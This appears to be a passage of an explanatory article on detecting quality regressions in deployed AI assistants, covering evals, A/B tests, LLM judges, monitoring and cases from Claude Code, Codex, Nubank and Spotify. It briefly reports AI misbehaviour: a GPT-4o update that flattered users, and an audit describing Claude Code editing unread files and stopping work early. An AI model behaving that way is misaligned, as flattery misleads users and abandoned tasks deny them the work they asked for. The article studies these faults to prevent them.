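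Splitting the data into more groups creates more chances of a false alarm. A company with three kinds of chip, four models and five software versions has 60 combinations. At the 5% level, about three of them would look faulty at each check even if nothing was wrong. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the team needs a much stricter threshold, which raises the number of requests needed from 20 to about 44. That is still far fewer than it would take to find the fault in the overall average.

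The groups also differ in ways unrelated to the software. People may return after an hour mainly to their hardest projects, so resumed sessions could have a lower success rate even without a bug. The team should therefore compare resumed sessions in the new version with resumed sessions in the old one.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified 53% of the public AI incidents it could verify as silent, meaning they set off no ordinary alarm. The true share may be higher, since an incident has to be discovered before it can become public. A system can respond quickly, return no error messages and stay online while it gives one group of users wrong answers. The study recommends also tracking the quality and length of answers, their similarity to earlier answers, and how recent their source documents are.

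OpenAI used this kind of splitting when users complained about Codex, its coding agent, in the fall of 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product measures had shown a problem. The team then ran evals on each type of hardware and built models to predict, hour by hour, whether users kept using the product, with inputs including software version, operating system, server cluster and hardware. Both methods pointed to slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI removed. The team also found a bug that had made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

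Some monitoring is very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly asks a model for a single token and records the probabilities of the possible tokens. If those probabilities shift, something in the model or its servers has probably changed. The researchers checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. At the prices they used, hourly checks on one service would cost about 14 cents a year. The method can't show whether a change made the answers worse, but a team can use it to decide where and when to run a more expensive test.

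### Why user reports worked, and why they were slow

Users found these faults because together they tried far more combinations of server, software version and working habit than any test suite. They could also compare the product with how it behaved before. A programmer who has used an agent on the same project for months may notice when it starts forgetting decisions. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the 2026 problems because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

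But the routing fix came 30 days after the error began, and Anthropic took 34 days to restore the longer reasoning. In both years the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Suppose a service has 100,000 users and 1,000 complain in an ordinary week. If a fault affects 800 people and a tenth of them write in, complaints rise by only 8%, which a price change or a popular post could also cause. Users' standards also rise over time, as the study of Arena votes on unchanged models found, so a team has some reason to doubt a general claim that its product has declined.

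Doubting users' complaints can also drive them away. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints about Claude Code, and several said they had canceled their subscriptions.

The problems also took longer to diagnose because they had several causes at once. In August 2025 one user might see Thai characters, another broken code and a third nothing unusual, because each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately link them to that day's routine server change. In 2026 the three changes again reached different groups of users at different times. The word limit lasted only four days, probably because engineers were already looking for causes when they released it.

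Users can also be right that their results have gotten worse even when there is no single cause. Tibo found no large problem that explained the complaints about Codex. But more sessions were growing so long that the software had to summarize the conversation and start again from the summary, and in evals, performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. Some people were therefore getting worse results partly because they were giving Codex longer jobs.

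Privacy rules make regressions harder to investigate. Anthropic limits when its engineers can open users' conversations, especially those that nobody has reported. This protects customers who paste in confidential code or medical details, but engineers may be unable to see the conversation they need to reproduce a fault. If a user gives up without sending feedback, engineers have little evidence of what went wrong.

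Companies can partly get around this limit. OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a privacy-preserving method to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, including how often they succeeded. Such a method could show that resumed sessions were failing more often, but an engineer would still need an example to find out why.

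Some faults are found only by a very persistent user. John Zachary Fitch describes one in Codex that shipped on October 1, 2025, and was still there when he reported it on January 8, 2026. It caused programs started by Codex to run with different settings from the user's own, without an obvious error message. OpenAI's October investigation included evals of every version since 0.40, and the fault arrived in version 0.43, but it appeared only in public releases on computers set up in certain ways.

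User reports are least useful when nobody is watching the agent work. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out that a person can correct a weak answer in conversation, but in an automated process the damage may not appear until several tasks later.

### An outside audit of Claude Code

The most detailed complaint of 2026 came from Stella Laurenzo, whom PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified as the person behind an anonymous-looking GitHub account. Laurenzo wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, and published an audit, written by Claude, of 6,852 Claude Code session files. The full text, in benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, shows that the files came from one engineer's work on four projects between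 January 30 and April 1.

The audit found that the agent read 6.6 files per edit up to February 12, but only 2.0 from March 8 to 23. The share of edits made to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The engineer interrupted it 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls at first and 11.4 times by the end of March. These large changes fit the complaint that Claude had begun to edit code before understanding it.

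Anthropic's three changes can explain only the last part of the decline in reads per edit, though InfoQ judged that the symptoms aligned closely with them. The weekly figure fell from 21.8 in late January to 3.2 in the week of February 23, before the first change, and then ranged from 1.6 to 2.5. The data end six days after the caching bug appeared and two weeks before the word limit was introduced.

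The audit blamed a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that this affected only the display, but that two other changes would have affected how long Claude reasoned: the lower default in early March, and a setting introduced on February 9 that let the model decide how long to think. The February change fits the timing better, though it can't account for the drop in the first week.

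The engineer also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, on more projects, so he may have given each session less guidance. In the audit, a filter he wrote to catch phrases such as "good stopping point" caught 173 violations after March 8 and none before. But he built the filter by adding phrases after specific incidents, so the earlier zero is not a fair baseline. The total of 173 also matches neither the sum of the categories, which is 149, nor the sum of the daily figures, which is 176.

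The audit is good evidence that Claude Code behaved differently for one heavy user, but weak evidence about the cause. Its most useful idea may be measuring reads per edit. A company could calculate this for every version of its agent without anyone reading a conversation, and then investigate a sudden fall.

### Would better tests have been enough?

The broader evaluation that showed a 3% drop is the best argument that Anthropic simply needed better tests. Anthropic had that evaluation or could have built it, and running it before April 16 would probably have stopped Anthropic from releasing the word limit. Other faults were also fairly simple to test for. A program can search English answers for Thai characters. It can also simulate an hour's gap in a session, continue for several turns and check that the old reasoning disappears only once.

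However, the right test is easier to choose after users have described the symptoms. Engineers already suspected a problem when they ran the broader evaluation. Before a release, they would have had to decide whether one bad result among many was real, and a broad suite produces false alarms, just as a long list of guardrail metrics does. The drop in Anthropic's test appeared with two models, so chance is a less likely explanation, but a team that ran each task once with one model could reasonably have dismissed it.

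Better reviews might have caught the caching bug. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, along with the related code, and the reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had shipped the bug three weeks before it released Opus 4.7.

The routing error is a harder case for this view, because an evaluation on a correctly configured test server would have passed. The model was fine, and the fault was in how live requests reached it. To catch it, Anthropic needed tests on the live system, with results split by server. The tests had already measured the loss in quality from the lower reasoning default, but they couldn't measure how long users were willing to wait for a better answer.

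## How teams combine the methods and settle conflicts between them

Every check misses some faults, so most teams use several. Anthropic compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, an analogy from safety engineering. If a fault slips through a hole in one slice, another will probably stop it. Automated tests run on every change, A/B tests check significant changes, and monitoring, user feedback and weekly transcript reading continue after release.

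*Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024) proposes a funnel instead. Several large technology companies report that only 10–20% of their ideas succeed, so a team gains most by discarding the failures early. The funnel uses software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 distinction between verification, which checks that a change does what its makers intended, and validation, which checks that it helps users. Spotify now applies this to language models, using evals for verification and experiments for validation.

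For the shop, an eval can check that replies are half as long and still include the return deadline. Both criteria are necessary, so a prompt that fails either one goes back to the engineers, but a prompt that passes both may still not help anyone. Schultzberg and Ottens usually treat a successful A/B test as sufficient.

### Where layers and funnels fail

Combining checks protects users well only if the checks miss different faults. Suppose three checks each catch 80% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of faults get past all three. But suppose none of the checks can detect 15% of faults, and each catches 94% of the rest. Each check still catches about 80% overall, but about 15% of faults reach users, and a fourth check of the same kind would hardly help.

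Neither the evals nor the A/B test that OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update measured flattery. The warning from OpenAI's testers could have made up for this, but testers' warnings protect users only if they can stop a release.

It helps to combine checks that use different inputs and different judges. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a design for business AI systems, pairs a curated test set with a canary release on live documents. A fix can do well on the curated set and still fail on customers' unusual documents.

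A funnel can also reject good changes. If each of five stages wrongly rejects 10% of the good changes that reach it, the funnel loses 41% of them. This can happen when a team treats an unnecessary criterion as necessary, as with Zapier's single-step tests, which marked down stronger models for taking a different route. A funnel also ends at release, so it can't catch a server fault that develops later without any change to the product. A team can use the funnel to decide on a planned change and keep the layers running afterward.

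### What product teams report

Claude Code's engineers added evals only after people were using the product, and now combine them with monitoring, A/B tests and user research. Bolt, whose agent builds web apps, also started after it had many users and, according to Anthropic, built its eval system in three months. Programs inspect the code, other agents try the finished apps in a browser, and LLM judges check whether the agent followed instructions. Starting late is harder because the team has to work out from a live product what success was supposed to mean.

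Descript's evals for its video-editing agent check that the agent doesn't break anything, does what the user asked, and does it well. People graded the results at first. LLM judges now grade them using the product team's criteria, and people check the judges periodically. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript replays real users' projects whenever it changes the model, which gives the team figures for quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours. Descript now also uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide further development.

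Zapier looks for failures worth turning into tests by asking users "Did this run do what you expected?" just after an agent finishes. Adding this question brought in more feedback. Wilinski and Balocco also look for indirect signals. A user who tests an agent and then switches it on is probably satisfied, while one who rephrases the same request is probably frustrated. A language model groups these frustrations into a weekly report. Zapier was also trying out separate sets of regression tests and "aspirational" tests, such as completing 200 tool calls in a row. The final check is an A/B test, for example on 5% of traffic, that tracks feedback, activation and retention.

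Photoroom, which makes software for online sellers, relies heavily on A/B tests to choose its models. *Our Setup for A/B Testing LLMs with Millions of Users* lists the outcomes the company compares, including how many users export an image, how long that takes and how many pay. A model that does 90% of the job three times as fast as another usually brings in more paying customers, even though an eval that scored only answer quality would rank the slower model higher.

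The most detailed figures come from Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps customers locate their new bank cards. The team used LLM judges to drop weak versions and released 10 others, each to 1% of traffic at first. In A/B tests, the agent's satisfaction score rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of customers who needed no human rose by 29 points. The bank tracks both figures because a team can raise satisfaction by passing every difficult customer to a person.

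Versions that failed fewer of Nubank's evals also tended to satisfy customers more. But these versions differed greatly. The baseline could only look up articles and transfer customers to a human, while later versions could track a card and send a new one. The pattern is therefore little evidence that evals can predict the effect of a change as small as one new line in a prompt.

The relationship between eval failures and satisfaction also varied between products, so the card agent's results could not have been used to predict the debt agent's. In the card agent's best versions, failures fell by 20–25 points while satisfaction rose by 37. In the debt agent, failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40.

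These companies describe what they do, but none compares its mix of methods with a simpler one. Anthropic's examples also come from its own customers. The accounts show that these combinations can work, but not that every part is worth doing.

### Releasing the shorter replies

Suppose the shop has grown, and 20,000 new customers a week now write to its assistant. The team wants to cut replies from 180 words to about 90 without making them less helpful. Before starting, the team writes down a stop rule for each stage so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. All the numbers here are invented.

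| Stage | Result | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite: 100 old cases, five runs each | Replies average 95 words, but four cases lose the return deadline. An engineer fixes the prompt, and all cases pass | Stop if a run skips an identity check or refunds the wrong amount, or if more than one other case gets worse |
| LLM judge: 600 recent messages, 100 of them also graded by the support manager | After correction, the share of good replies rises by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −8 to +10 | Stop if the whole interval is below zero |
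| Staff use: 40 employees use the exact public version for a week | Two support agents separately report that replies to angry customers sound curt | Stop if two people report the same problem, or one can reproduce a serious fault |
| Canary release: 2,000 random customers for a week | A tool call fails in 23 conversations, against about 20 expected | Return to the old prompt automatically at 40 |
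| A/B test: 40,000 customers per group for four weeks | Task completion is 60.3%, against 60.0% with the old prompt. Cancelled orders are 2.1%, against 2.0% | Stop if the intervals allow a fall in completion of more than 1 point, or a rise in cancellations of more than half a point |
| Session review: 200 conversations with the new prompt | Five people returning gifts never learn that they can use a gift receipt | Stop if reviewers find a serious fault, or a repeated one that engineers can't fix |

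The team stops the release at the staff stage because of the complaint about curt replies. It adds an instruction to acknowledge the customer's problem in one sentence, then reruns the regression suite and the judge because fixing the tone might remove the deadline again.

#### Correcting the judge

The judge needs special care because the change affects length. *AI Evals* recommends that an expert label 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure. A plausible prompt can still produce a poor judge. At Nubank, a judge with a hand-written prompt was right 68.9% of the time on one task, while always guessing the more common label would have scored 77.8%. Automatically rewriting the prompt raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, though on only about 27 test examples.

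Even an accurate judge can get the comparison between two prompts backward. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Mårten Schultzberg, 2026; not Claire Schultzberg, who co-wrote the funnel paper) gives an example that fits the shop. Suppose the true share of good replies rises from 63% with the old prompt to 65% with the new one. The judge fails 95% of bad replies from either prompt, but passes 90% of good replies from the old prompt and only 87% from the new one. Its overall pass rate falls from 58.55% to 58.3%, so a 2-point improvement looks like a 0.25-point loss. Running more messages would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

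Expert grades for replies from both prompts can correct this error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) works through a constructed case in which a student adds two dozen style rules to make a program's feedback plainer. The judge prefers longer text, and a small set of human labels corrects for that. For the shop, a simple version of the correction is:

corrected difference = judge's difference on all messages + (manager's difference − judge's difference on the messages both graded)

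On all 600 messages, the judge's pass rate is 3 points lower for short replies than for long ones. On the 100 messages that both graded, the manager passes 84 long replies and 85 short ones, while the judge passes 83 and 80. The manager's difference between short and long replies is therefore 4 points higher than the judge's, so the corrected difference is −3 + 4, or +1 point. The margin of error is about nine points if the manager and the judge differ on roughly a fifth of the messages. This stage can therefore catch a serious loss of quality but can't confirm a small gain.

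#### Customers in the canary and the A/B test

The canary's limit of 40 failures is also meant to catch large faults. A fault that tripled the failure rate would almost always trigger the limit, but one that doubled the rate would trigger it only about half the time.

The team can watch for harm during the A/B test by using a sequential test, which allows repeated checks. Schultzberg and Ottens recommend it for stopping bad experiments early but not for deciding to ship. An experiment that stops at its first significant result tends to exaggerate the effect. The exaggeration matters little if the team is discarding the change, but it would mislead a team that wanted to know how much the change helped.

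Here the 95% interval for task completion runs from −0.4 to +1.0 points, and the interval for cancelled orders runs from −0.1 to +0.3. Both intervals are within the limits. Even if short replies had no effect on completion, the test would have about an 18% chance of failing the completion rule.

The gift returns were too rare to affect these averages, and nobody had written a test for them. The team restores the missing instruction, adds the five conversations to the regression suite and reruns it. The team can then release the prompt without another four-week test, because the edit affects few replies and restores information that customers used to get.

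### Learning from each experiment

Spotify recommends running the judge on conversations from both groups after an A/B test ends. The team can then see whether customers did better with the version the judge preferred. Over many experiments, the team also learns how changes in the eval score relate to changes in live results.

Schultzberg turns that record into a rule for deciding whether a new change needs an A/B test. The example is a support agent whose team has 200 past experiments. After correcting for measurement error, the relationship, in percentage points, is roughly:

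expected live change = 0.05 + 0.093 × (eval change − 0.5)

Actual results scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. If the eval score rises by 2 points, the expected live gain is 0.19 points, and there is a 19% chance that the change doesn't help. A team that accepts at most a 10% risk of a wrong decision would therefore run an A/B test. It could skip the test and ship the change if the eval score rose by at least 2.94 points, or skip the test and drop the change if the score fell by at least 3.02 points.

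Under this rule, a team would ship 14% of changes and drop 6% without an A/B test, but would still need to test the other 80%. The example is fairly generous because it assumes that eval changes explain 60% of the variation in live results. On real data from 183 headline tests at the news site Upworthy, they explained about 2%. A headline could have skipped the test only if its eval score rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The judge rated the headlines for clarity, while the live tests measured clicks, so an eval closer to the outcome might have done better.

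The rule also works only for changes like those in the record. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, eval scores predicted live results well for one kind of change and barely for a second kind. A rule based on both kinds together was meant to let through at most 5% of unhelpful changes, but 10.6% of the shipped changes of the second kind were unhelpful. The shop therefore shouldn't use its experience with new models to approve a prompt edit.

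When a team ships changes based on eval scores without running experiments, it doesn't see how those changes perform live. The scores could stop predicting live performance without the team noticing. Schultzberg proposes running A/B tests on a random sample of these changes.

### When the signals conflict

If the evals look good but customers do worse, the team should go back to the old version before looking for the reason. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, values the discipline to discard a change more than the ability to ship one. Rydberg wrote this on the blog for testing software that Spotify sells, but the advice is sensible when a guardrail metric has moved by more than chance would explain.

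To find the reason, the team can run the judge on the live conversations. If the judge also scores the old version higher there, the test messages were probably unlike real ones. If it still scores the new version higher, it may be biased or may be measuring something that doesn't matter to customers. An expert can tell which by grading a sample of conversations from both groups.

An eval result can also get worse while customers' results improve. When Nubank moved its card agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, replies became wordier and failed the conciseness eval more often. But they failed the other evals less often, and customers' results improved. This suggests that the conciseness eval alone shouldn't have been able to block the release, though it doesn't prove that customers like long replies, because so much else changed.

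Conflicts are harder to settle when the A/B test looks good but expert testers are uneasy, because a vague objection could delay any release. The team can ask the testers for examples and turn them into a test. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI could have given the old and new models 100 poor business ideas and had testers compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. That would have taken a day or two. A team should also record how often its testers' objections are right, to know how much weight to give the next one.

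When a version wins more votes but is less accurate, averaging the two scores can hide its errors. Suppose version A wins 60% of staff votes and gives the right return deadline in 94% of cases, while version B wins 40% and is right in 99%. If votes count for three quarters of the total, A wins by 68.5 to 54.75, although it misstates the deadline six times as often. The shop should set a minimum for accuracy, such as 98%, and use votes only to choose between versions that meet it. *AI Evals* similarly suggests reporting the checks that can block a release separately from the faults a team can tolerate.

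### Rules adopted after the incidents

Before the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI could block a launch over the results of tests for direct harms, but it used tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. Afterward, it promised to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on testers' judgment even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let some volunteers try certain models early, and describe known limitations when it announced an update.

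Anthropic made more specific promises in April 2026:

- More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evals on each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- Any change that might make Claude less intelligent will also get a waiting period and a gradual release.

Some of these rules would probably have worked on the faults that prompted them. OpenAI's rule would have given its managers grounds to hold the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic did find the harm from Claude Code's word limit once it ran a broad set of evals. The case for having staff use the public version is weaker, because engineers missed the bug that cleared Claude's reasoning even when they tested public versions.

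Both lists are promises, and they came too early to show whether the rules would work. OpenAI published its list four days after it began withdrawing the update, and Anthropic published its own three days after removing the word limit. The lists do show what each company thought had gone wrong. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI's announcements mention known limitations. To judge the other rules, they would need to know how many releases those rules have delayed or blocked at each company, and how many regressions have still reached users.

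### Which method suits which fault

The ratings in this table are rough, and a careful team can improve on some of them.

| Fault | Automated evaluation | Crowdsourced votes | A/B test | Monitoring, reports and session review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known bug** | Strong: a regression test repeats the exact case | Weak: volunteers are unlikely to recreate it | Weak: a few failures barely move an average | Fair: users may report it, but only after it has affected them |
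| **Unforeseen use** | Weak: nobody has written a test for it | Fair: volunteers bring varied prompts, but few about this product | Fair: results may fall without showing why | Strong: a transcript shows what the customer was trying to do |
| **False but pleasing answer** | Strong if the team knows the right answer | Weak: voters may like it too | Weak with ratings, better with later outcomes such as refused returns | Fair: reviewers can check facts, but satisfied users rarely complain |
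| **Rare infrastructure fault** | Weak: the test server may not have the fault | Weak: votes may come from other servers | Weak: too few requests fail to change the average | Strong if the team splits results by server and version |
| **Slow harm** | Weak: the test ends within hours | Weak: people vote just after reading | Fair if a group keeps the old version for months | Fair: departures and complaints come late and have many causes |
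| **Severe misuse** | Strong for attacks the team can think of, with no risk to customers | Weak: voters reward helpfulness, and someone planning harm may like the answer | Unsuitable: cases are rare, and waiting for them is dangerous | Fair: alerts can limit the damage from attacks that get through |

None of the methods is good at detecting harm that develops slowly. Hands-on testers can help if they know what to look for, such as an assistant that encourages a lonely user to keep talking, but only later measurements can show how many users this harms.

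### Small teams, regulated products and frontier laboratories

At its original size of 300 customers a week, the shop would depend mainly on a regression suite and on reading conversations. *AI Evals* suggests that one person who knows the customers should spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change, and then read 10 to 20 conversations a week. The shop could read more. If a fault affects 5% of conversations, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one affected conversation, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The shop should also make it easy to restore the old prompt, because many faults will appear only after release.

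Services that use a language model to predict the winner of an A/B test may appeal to small teams. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), written by the makers of such a service, warns that published collections of A/B tests contain mostly successful changes. A model that always picks the new version would therefore be right 75–85% of the time without helping anyone decide. Their product gives no answer for about half of its inputs, and a test of it on new data was inconclusive.

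Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes using a language model to predict how often people would click on Upworthy's headlines. The model's raw predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect of changing a headline. Some corrections worked, but they needed data from many past experiments of the same kind, which a small team doesn't have.

A regulated company has to do more before any customer sees a change. At Nubank, three specialists label each example used to check the judges, and the majority decides. The team removes or masks customers' identities, and staff can open conversations only for a limited time and under audit. The agents can't make final credit decisions on their own, and they hand a conversation to a human when they have low confidence in their reply. When reviewers can't see real conversations, *AI Evals* suggests working with experts who are allowed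 to see them and using invented data only as a last resort.

Frontier laboratories, which build the most capable models, have plenty of users for A/B tests, but even a small trial reaches many people. A canary release of the GPT-4o update to 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have reached about five million people. OpenAI therefore checks whether its most advanced models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon before launching them, and has people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behavior.
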